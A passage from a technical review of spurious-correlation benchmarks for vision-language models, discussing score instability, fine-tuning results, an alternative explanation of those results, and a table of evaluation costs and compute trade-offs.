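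The scores are also less stable than their error bars indicate. Llama-3.2-11B scores 37.9% on the original questions in the preprint by Yang and colleagues, but 25.3% in the final version, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Whatever changed between the versions clearly stayed fixed across the repeated runs.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the generated pictures with spurious features and tested them on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that the models had needed shortcuts to reach their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions.

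A simpler possibility is that the model learns to reject obvious answers, because the most obvious answer is wrong in all the fine-tuning pictures. A model tuned on reversed Colored MNIST can similarly learn to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. Rejecting obvious answers would raise accuracy on the new spurious correlations and lower it on ordinary questions. Testing the fine-tuned models on the pictures without spurious features would help to decide between the explanations, since a model that rejects obvious answers should do badly there.

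### Substitutes and their costs

| Step | What changes for a pretrained model | Cost in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Build environments | Filter the pretraining data, or leave out whole datasets if only the classifier is under test | 31,000 labelled images and days of GPU time per model, or 17 short fits |
| Train an oracle | Use counterfactual inputs to measure the effect of a suspected feature | About $310 for 3,880 images, plus human checking |
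| Check the benchmark | Compare accuracy with and without the feature on new counterfactual inputs | About $200 to repeat the SpuriVerse check |
| Choose hyperparameters | Nothing, but the choice now includes the pretrained weights, layer and prompt | 136 fits per candidate layer in the prompt study |
| Repeat the pipeline | Repeat everything after pretraining, and compare several pretrained models | 850 fits for 50 repetitions of the prompt study |
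| Score the results | Nothing, except that single-class datasets need detection and false alarm rates | None |

Counterfactual inputs replace only part of the oracle baseline. They measure how much a feature affects an existing model, but not how well a model could do if it had never learned to use that feature. Estimating that best attainable score for a web-scale model would require filtering the data and pretraining again, so most evaluations will not have it and cannot report the gap closed.

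The prompt study needs little compute because its classifier is simple. If a fine-tuned language model replaced logistic regression, 17 folds would require 17 fine-tuning runs, and 50 repetitions would require 850. A developer with less compute could group related datasets into five or six folds and use the runs saved for repetitions. Grouping also keeps near-copies in the same fold, although each classifier then has less training data.
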